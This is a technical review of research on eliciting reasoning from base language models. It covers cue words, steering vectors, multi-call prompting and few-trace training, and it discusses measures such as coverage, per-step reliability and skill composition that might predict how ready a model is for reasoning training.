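"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data. To test whether this is why the word elicits reasoning, Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mid-training mixture and repeated that stage of training.

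After training on the original data, the model got 2.4% of MATH-500 problems right when its answers opened with "Chicken". Asked to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10, it wrote a problem about chicken nuggets instead. After training on the edited data, it began "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and reached (a + 5)(b + 2). Its MATH-500 score with "Chicken" was then 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay". A similar edit replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then raised accuracy as much as "Think step by step" did, although both scores stayed below 17%.

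So a cue works through an association learned in training, whatever the word means. Further training data can also change what a cue elicits. In a third version of the data, "Okay" introduced questions instead of solutions, and the resulting model responded to "Okay" by writing a new question and scored 0.2%. The same model scored 40.1% with "Chicken", so a test using only "Okay" would have missed its ability to do mathematics.

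The association is only half of what a cue needs, because the model must also be able to do the reasoning that follows. On unedited data, Olmo-3-7B scored 31.9% with "Okay" after 10 billion tokens of mid-training and 75.4% after the full 100 billion. The cue was the same, so the model had become better at continuing from it. (The shorter run also stopped before the learning rate had fallen very far, which probably lowered its score.)

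In SmolLM3-3B, editing a little over a thousand training documents was enough to make a new word a weak cue for reasoning, but not a full one. Reasoning traces made up 0.55% of the model's final training mixture, and changing "Okay" to "Chicken" at the start of 1,371 of them raised the score with "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%, while "Okay" still gave 19.0%. When the researchers increased the traces to 10% of the mixture and edited about 25,500 openings, the two words worked equally well, at about 26%.

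The original cue, "Okay", already improved the scores of both Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B at the end of ordinary pretraining, before mid-training, and its advantage grew during mid-training. That early effect may be why the word still worked in the model whose mid-training data no longer contained it. Ordinary text presumably includes many passages in which people write "okay" and then work something out.

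### Steering towards a reasoning model

Steering tests more directly whether a base model already has the steps that reasoning models use. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) studied nine pairs of a base model and a reasoning model developed from it.

They first used patterns in the reasoning model's activations to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind they trained one steering vector in the base model. The base model then wrote answers while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. The measure of success is

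share recovered = (steered score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

A negative share means that steering lowered the score. The last column uses 1,000 further problems from MATH.

| Base model | Reasoning model | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Other MATH problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained with RL* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
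| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| *Distilled from R1* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| *SFT, then RL* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

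Steering recovered 76% of the gap on average for the RL pairs and 11% for the other five. Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation adds or changes the steps themselves.

The effect of size depends on whether one measures the share of RL's gain that steering recovers or the number of points it adds. In the RL pairs, the share recovered on MATH-500 falls from 95% at 0.5B to 60% at 32B. But RL had added only 9 points to the 0.5B model and 35 to the 32B model, so steering added almost 9 points at 0.5B and 21 at 32B. These pairs show no sign of a minimum size, although the 0.5B model still scored only 36% after steering.

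In the distilled pairs, steering did nothing useful at 1.5B and 8B and helped somewhat at 14B and 32B. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models can already carry out more of the teacher's steps. But the evidence for a size trend is weak. The 1.5B and 8B base models are also the only ones in the table that are not general Qwen models, and between the 14B and 32B Qwen models, the share rises on GSM8K but falls on both sets of MATH problems.

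Three pairs use the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It scored 82% on MATH-500 when steered towards the RL model and 66% when steered towards either of the others, so 66% cannot be the limit of what it can do. The lower score may mean that the other two reasoning models use steps the base model lacks, or only that the method found poor vectors for those steps, a possibility Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

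Some of the recovered gap is probably due to format, since the 32B base model scored lower than the 14B one on all three tests before steering, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. All answers were also limited to 2,048 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about very long reasoning. The method needs a lot of guidance from a finished reasoning model at every step, including where to steer, in which direction and how strongly, so it is useful for studying elicitation but not for achieving it with few resources. The vectors themselves still mattered, since random ones of the same length made the scores worse than no steering.

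### Prompting beyond mathematics

*NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) tested a far more elaborate form of prompting on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models are post-trained and have a thinking mode that users can switch off, so the results concern what prompts can do rather than what pretraining provides. With thinking off, the model picks two specialised prompts, for example one for tracking constraints and one for checking a candidate answer. It runs them in separate calls and repeats the cycle until it settles on an answer. One decision takes 11 to 39 calls.

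In mathematics, the method worked well only with the larger model. At 8B it scored 29.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 25.6% for the plain model and 74.4% for thinking mode, and it lowered the MATH-500 score by about 4 points. At 32B it raised the AIME score from 36.7% to about 69%, above the 63.3% of thinking mode. These runs could also use Python, which may account for some of the gain. Thinking mode also did unexpectedly worse at 32B than at 8B, so this comparison may be too favourable to the prompts.

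At 8B, the prompt clearly failed to bring out an ability that the model has, since the model solved more than twice as many problems in thinking mode with the same weights.

Javadov and colleagues also used CogBench, a set of seven tasks from psychology experiments, where a score of 0 is random behaviour and 1 is average human behaviour. In the balloon task, a player earns more by inflating a balloon further but loses everything if it bursts. In the restless bandit, the player chooses between slot machines whose payouts drift. The two-step task rewards planning one move ahead. The rows for these three tasks show rewards, and the last row shows how readily the model tries options it knows less about.

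| Task | 8B, plain | 8B, prompts | 8B, thinking | 32B, plain | 32B, prompts | 32B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Restless bandit | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| Two-step | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 2.67 | 1.26 |
| Directed exploration | 0.12 | 1.36 | 0.51 | −1.13 | −0.61 | 3.18 |

Javadov and colleagues found risk-taking and decisions under uncertainty the hardest abilities to recover, but the shortfall appears only at 14B and 32B. On the restless bandit, the prompts did equally well at 8B and 32B while thinking mode improved, so the larger prompted models fell short of better thinking-mode performance.

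As the model got larger, the prompts went from behind thinking mode to well ahead of it on the two-step task, but they became less effective at eliciting directed exploration. They had a large advantage in exploration at 8B, but at 32B the prompted model explored less than a random player would, apparently because it strongly preferred options that had already rewarded it. The two-step and exploration figures each come from a single session or fitted estimate, so these reversals need to be replicated.

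### Compared with training on traces

None of these studies trained a copy of the same model on a few hundred traces, so any comparison has to combine experiments with different prompts and token limits. The closest match is Ren and colleagues' eight-pass training on long traces, which used the same Qwen3 base models.

| Base model | Method | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Token cue | 43.6 → 65.6 | 2.4 → 10.4 |
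| Qwen3-4B | Long traces | 70.8 → 86.2 | 11.0 → 30.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Token cue | 72.2 → 86.6 | 10.1 → 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Long traces | 77.8 → 95.1 | 14.7 → 66.0 |

The untrained 4B model scored higher under Ren and colleagues' test conditions than it did with a cue under the other conditions, so a better prompt may provide some of what a cue adds. At 14B the starting scores are closer, and training on traces improved results on the hardest problems much more than the cue did. Even Ren and colleagues' run on about 2,500 repeated traces reached twice the cued model's score on AIME 2024.

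Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached almost the same score on MATH-500 with both methods, 65.0% with the 817 LIMO traces and 66.1% with the best opening, although its starting score was 11 points higher in the cue experiment. The model's short context window may have limited both results.

Below 2 billion parameters, steering seems to work where traces do not. It helped the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen2.5 models, whereas long traces alone never brought the instruction-tuned 0.5B version back to its starting score. But these results aren't directly comparable, because steering imitated small RL models that scored only 37% and 59% on MATH-500, while the traces came from R1 and involved far longer reasoning. A fair test would steer a small model towards R1's reasoning. The closest attempt, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, recovered almost nothing.

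Llama-3.1-8B responded to neither cues nor steering, but its instruction-tuned version gained 12 points in mathematics after training on Yu and colleagues' 22,000 shorter traces. The methods are harder to compare at 32B because the steering experiments used the Qwen2.5 base model and the experiments with few traces, including the one with 29, used its instruction-tuned version. For the psychology tasks, Javadov and colleagues compared their prompts only with other prompting methods and thinking mode, so it is unclear whether a few traces would improve a model's handling of risk.

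## Can a base model's readiness be measured beforehand?

A base model's readiness can be partly measured beforehand. Sampling many answers from a model before RL predicts its score afterwards well, but predicts its improvement much less reliably. Nobody has yet shown that such a measurement predicts the effect of training on a few hundred traces.

Some possible signs of a base model's readiness are easier to measure than the "complete" knowledge in the Less-Is-More hypothesis. Researchers can measure how much probability the model already gives to good answers, how reliably it takes each step, and whether it can carry out and combine the individual skills that a solution needs.

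### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare a model with a reference, meaning a source of answers that are good at least some of the time. For a complete answer y, let ref(y) and model(y) be the probabilities that the two give it. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = probability that ref(y) / model(y) ≥ N, for an answer y drawn from the reference

This is the share of the reference's answers that the model produces at most 1/N as often as the reference does, so a lower value is better. If the reference produces a certain proof 10% of the time and the model produces it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 100, so the proof counts toward this share at N = 50 but not at N = 200.

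In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a checker keeps the best. Chen and colleagues prove that this works well if Cov_N is small, but cannot work well in general if Cov_N is large. When the checker can recognise a correct answer, the success rate of best-of-N is pass@N.

Pretraining minimises the average loss instead, and a model can lower that average while losing rare good answers. Suppose model A gives every good answer a quarter of its reference probability, which adds 2 bits of loss per answer. Model B matches the reference on 90% of the answers but gives each of the rest only 1/1,024 of its reference probability, which adds 10 bits of loss on those answers, or 1 bit on average. Model B has the lower average loss, but at N = 100 it misses 10% of the answers, while model A misses none.

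A model can also have high loss but good coverage. If an answer occurs once in 10,000 examples and a model trained on 1,000 examples gives it zero probability, the model has infinite expected loss but misses only 0.01% of answers. On a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that a model's overall fit to the data kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted pass@N better than fit did when N was large.

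Their main theorem explains why pretraining still tends to produce good coverage. It concerns n independent pairs of prompts and answers, and the model that gives those answers the highest probability out of a fixed class of models. It assumes that some model in the class matches the source of the data exactly. For N of at least 8, with high probability and up to constant factors,

Cov_N ≤ (fine complexity / n) / log N + coarse complexity / n

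Complexity here is the logarithm of the number of distinct models in the class. The fine version counts models as distinct even if their probabilities differ only slightly, while the coarse version counts them as distinct only if their probabilities differ by a large factor, which grows with N. Both terms shrink as the data grow. Neither depends explicitly on answer length, whereas the extra loss on a whole answer can grow in proportion to its length. A model can therefore cover long solutions better than its loss on them would suggest.

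The theorem's assumptions matter for thresholds. It applies only if the pretraining data contain good answers to the kind of problem in question. It also assumes the same mix of prompts before and after pretraining, and it describes the best-fitting model, which real training may not find. For one simple class of models, Chen and colleagues show that a single pass of standard gradient descent can produce a model whose coverage worsens with length.

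Nobody can calculate Cov_N for ordinary pretraining text, because the true probabilities of the text are unknown. An exception is distillation from a teacher whose token probabilities are available, where one could compare teacher and student on each trace before any training. However, a student that reasons equally well in different words would also score lower. In practice, researchers estimate coverage with pass@k at a large k.

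### Reliability over many steps

Coverage measures success on whole answers, but a long solution is a chain of steps. As in the 50-step calculation for AIME, if a solution has n independent steps, each correct with probability q, and the model doesn't correct any errors, the success rate is q^n.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 2% | below 0.1% |
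| 99% | 82% | 13% | below 0.1% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 37% |

Two models that get 99% and 99.9% of individual steps right differ in accuracy by 16 points on 20-step problems and by nearly 70 points on 200-step problems. Short tests have trouble measuring this difference, since on 1,000 single-step questions the first model would make about ten errors and the second about one.

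Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to give the length of task a model can complete with success rate s:

length = ln(s) / ln(q)

For a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%.

They also tested reliability separately from knowledge and planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Apart from the two 4B models, all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when answering without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, even though the prompt supplied all the facts and the whole plan, so size seems to improve reliability as well as knowledge.

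However, the steps were not independent. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation, models made more mistakes on later turns, and larger models were no more resistant. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were not affected. *Beyond pass@1*, a 2026 study of language-model agents, reports a similar departure from the formula. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts about 33% on tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%.

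Checking changes the calculation. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a checker with four rates: it catches a share c of wrong steps and repairs a share r of those, but it also flags a share f of correct steps and damages a share b of those. The reliability of a step becomes

q′ = q + (1 − q) × c × r − q × f × b

A model with per-step accuracy q = 99% has a 13% chance of getting 200 steps right. If it repairs 80% of its mistakes and raises no false alarms, that chance rises to 67%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of its correct steps and spoils one in ten of those, the chance is only 25%. If it spoils one in five, the chance falls to 9%, which is worse than without checking. Because a reliable model has far more correct steps than wrong ones, even rare false alarms can cancel the benefit of checking.

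Discarding a doubtful step and trying again is safer than editing it. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analyse a model that retries every step it rejects. Let e₊ be the share of wrong steps it accepts and e₋ the share of correct steps it rejects. With unlimited retries, each accepted step is right with probability

q(1 − e₋) / [q(1 − e₋) + (1 − q)e₊]

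This exceeds q whenever e₊ + e₋ is below 1, so the checker only has to be better than guessing. With q = 99%, e₊ = 20% and e₋ = 5%, the success rate over 200 steps is 65%. False alarms now mostly slow the process down.

Once a solution has gone wrong, retrying the current step cannot fix it, so the model must return to an earlier step. Yu, Xia and colleagues prove that such backtracking helps further on sufficiently long problems if the model rejects steps more often after a mistake than on the right path, and if it allows enough attempts at each step. In their experiments with tiny models trained on multiplication and Sudoku, RL made the models check their work more often but not much more accurately.

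The proof assumes that each retry is independent, but a real model's retries are not always so. For example, the 3B model in *Through the Valley* repeated its arithmetic mistake when it checked its work. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Moitra, Risteski and Foster, 2025) shows that a checker's small errors can also build up over a long answer, and proposes a form of random backtracking that is provably more robust. Estimating readiness for long reasoning would therefore require measuring how well a model checks its steps as well as how well it takes them.

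### Single skills and their combination

A model may perform each kind of step reliably but still fail to combine the steps into a solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) measures these two abilities separately. Primitive coverage is the model's success rate on the operation it performs worst among those a problem needs, when the prompt names the operation and supplies its input. Full-solution support is how often the model finds a complete solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest k that the available compute allows. Together, the two measures define three regimes.

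| Regime | Single operations | Complete solutions | Expected effect of RL | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Sampling finds them | Raises pass@1 more than pass@k | RL alone |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Very rare or absent | Raises both, but only if some attempts succeed | Worked combinations, easier problems or partial rewards |
| Acquisition-limited | Weak or missing | Very rare or absent | Little or none | Mid-training, SFT or distillation to supply the skills |

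In a fourth combination, a model solves whole problems but fails on the operations, which suggests a faulty test. The model may have memorised the answers or solved the problems another way.

Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each problem combined two to four operations, with F and G each appearing at least once.

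Qu trained three small models on F alone or on F and G separately, then gave some copies 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. All copies then received the same RL, which rewarded an attempt only if every step was right. The table shows single-attempt success on 150 new problems before and after RL.

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Gemma-3-1B (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
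| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

After training on operations F and G separately, Qwen3-1.7B performed each one perfectly but never combined them correctly. RL did not help because there were no complete successes to reward. Training on 100 combined examples brought the success rate to 6.4%, which was enough for RL to raise it to 45.2%.

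Gemma seems to be an exception, since it had also solved none of the new problems before RL. Qu later found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of those 6 just once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, it would usually fail all 9,600 attempts in the test on new problems. RL was apparently able to build on a success rate too low for the test to detect.

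The rows for 100 and 300 examples before any RL are closest to eliciting reasoning with little training, because the models in those rows learned only from a small set of worked solutions. The same 300 examples brought Qwen3-1.7B to 75.1% if it could already perform both operations and to 0.3% if it could perform only F. The other two models show the same contrast. This is direct evidence that a few hundred examples work far better when the model already has the component skills. However, the models that could perform both operations had received more training, and two string operations are very different from competition mathematics.

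Qu is more cautious about how much measuring single skills adds. Among models with no complete solutions, these measurements did not identify the one that RL could improve, because all three models that had learned F and G performed them almost perfectly. The test could also miss a skill, since models that encountered G only inside combined examples scored about zero on G alone, even when they used it correctly in some complete solutions.

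Other studies disagree about whether RL can teach models to combine skills without examples. Qu modelled the task on work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that RL could teach a model to combine two functions it had learned separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, models progressed from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts during RL only if SFT had included some two-part examples. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on pairs of mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that needed both. Gemma's rare successes suggest that these results may differ because some models occasionally find a combination by chance and others do not.

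Training on combinations may also be the better use of limited data. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on combined tasks improved single skills more than RL on single skills improved combined tasks.

### Which measurement predicts best?

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, compared predictors in an experiment that used over a million GPU-hours. They gave many copies of two instruction-tuned models different SFT and then the same RL, and averaged the scores over seven mathematics benchmarks. One set of runs varied the number of SFT examples and passes over them, and another varied the kind of example, such as short or long solutions.

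The table shows the rank correlation between each measurement after SFT and the score after RL. A value of 1 means the copies rank in the same order on both.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of training | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Kind of example | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
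| Kind of example | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Accuracy after SFT was consistently the weakest predictor of performance after RL. Repeating the same examples up to eight times raised this accuracy, but the model then performed worse after RL than it did with two passes. Training on the shortest solutions also gave quick improvements that did not last. Held-out loss revealed the overtraining, because it rose as a model began to memorise its examples. However, it can't be used to compare models trained on different kinds of examples, since each kind has its own typical loss.

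Pass@64 worked in both settings, but it was not always better than held-out loss. Kang and colleagues predicted the copies' scores, rather than their order, by fitting a line to half of the copies and testing it on the others. When the amount of training varied, held-out loss explained 79% of the variation in scores among the Mistral copies, and pass@64 explained 57%.

These results can be used to choose which SFT-trained version of a model to train with RL, but they don't show whether a new base model is above a threshold. Kang and colleagues left a third model, Qwen3-4B-Base, out of the comparison because it reached nearly the same score after RL whatever SFT it had received, which left very little variation to predict.

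There is less evidence for base models themselves. Bansal and colleagues found that pass@k before RL correlated with pass@k after it, and Shen and colleagues could predict scores after RL from pretraining loss. In robotics, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that among training stages with similar pass@1, those with higher pass@k at large k improved more in later training.

Most of these studies predict final scores, which partly reflect how good the model was to begin with. Gains, which matter for a threshold, are harder to predict. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, examined 18 post-training runs, most by other groups, on two 1.5B models. One was the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the other was a model DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. Duan looked at competition problems that each model solved in some attempts but fewer than about 10%.

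Mostly the same problems improved in separate runs on the same model, so the gains were not random. But the best measurements available before training explained only 30% of the predictable variation in gains for the distilled model and 24% for the base model, compared with 54% and 58% of the variation in final accuracy. The success rate before training correlated especially weakly with gains (0.19 and 0.29), partly because Duan studied only problems with low success rates. Gains correlated more strongly with how often a larger model of the same family solved the problem (0.52 and 0.45).

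The two 1.5B models also improved on different problems, with a correlation of only 0.25 between their gains. Readiness therefore seems to depend on the specific combination of model and problem, which neither a difficulty rating nor an overall score can capture. Duan's best predictor of a new run was an earlier run by a different group on the same model, which was more informative than any measurement of the untrained model.

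### When sampling finds nothing

A model that never solves a problem in testing may still be able to solve it. After 64 failures, a true success rate of up to 4.6% remains plausible at the 95% confidence level, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 straight failures. A poor prompt can also hide an ability. Olmo-3-7B, for example, reasoned far better after the word "Okay". Lucky guesses can make a model seem more capable than it is, so Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of successful attempts.

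Even a true success rate of zero blocks only some kinds of training. RL cannot learn from attempts that all fail, but *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) solved this problem by adding easier versions of the task to the training. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained on programming problems it had never solved, at first with partial rewards for each test its code passed. After a switch to all-or-nothing rewards, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before it suddenly found the method.

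Low coverage is a much more serious obstacle to RL and repeated sampling than to training on supplied traces, because traces show the model solutions it would never have sampled. Training on Qu's 100 examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from zero to 6.4% without any RL. Learning from traces may depend on whether the model can follow and reuse each step, which pass@k on whole problems does not measure. Qu's proposed test comes closer to measuring this by giving a model the first few steps of a correct solution and recording how often it completes the rest.

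Training on traces can also reduce coverage. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained models on solutions that followed one of several possible routes without explaining the choice. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at large k eventually fell, because the models became confident in one route even when it was wrong. With a set of GSM8K solutions, half in prose and half in code, pass@k held up much better when every problem had both kinds of solution than when each had only one.

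Bansal and colleagues' results also support using several solutions per problem. SFT with about 23 solutions per problem gave their early checkpoints higher pass@8 and pass@32 than RL did. Most small trace sets have only one solution per problem, so training on them may make a model more reliable but narrow the range of problems it can solve with many attempts.

When elicitation takes little compute, careful measurement beforehand may take more than trying it. By the standard approximations, generating 256 attempts at each of 500 problems, at 1,000 tokens per attempt, takes about as much compute as nine training passes through the 4.7 million tokens of the *s1* traces. A trial run also directly tests whether elicitation works. Measuring first makes more sense when the next step is a long RL run.

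Such measurements could still help to explain why elicitation fails, but nobody has reported the experiment needed to find out. It would measure pass@k, reliability on single steps and the ability to finish partial solutions in several base models with similar pass@1, then fine-tune each model on the same few hundred long traces. If one of these measurements predicted the gains across models of different sizes and families, it would define the threshold better than parameter count does.
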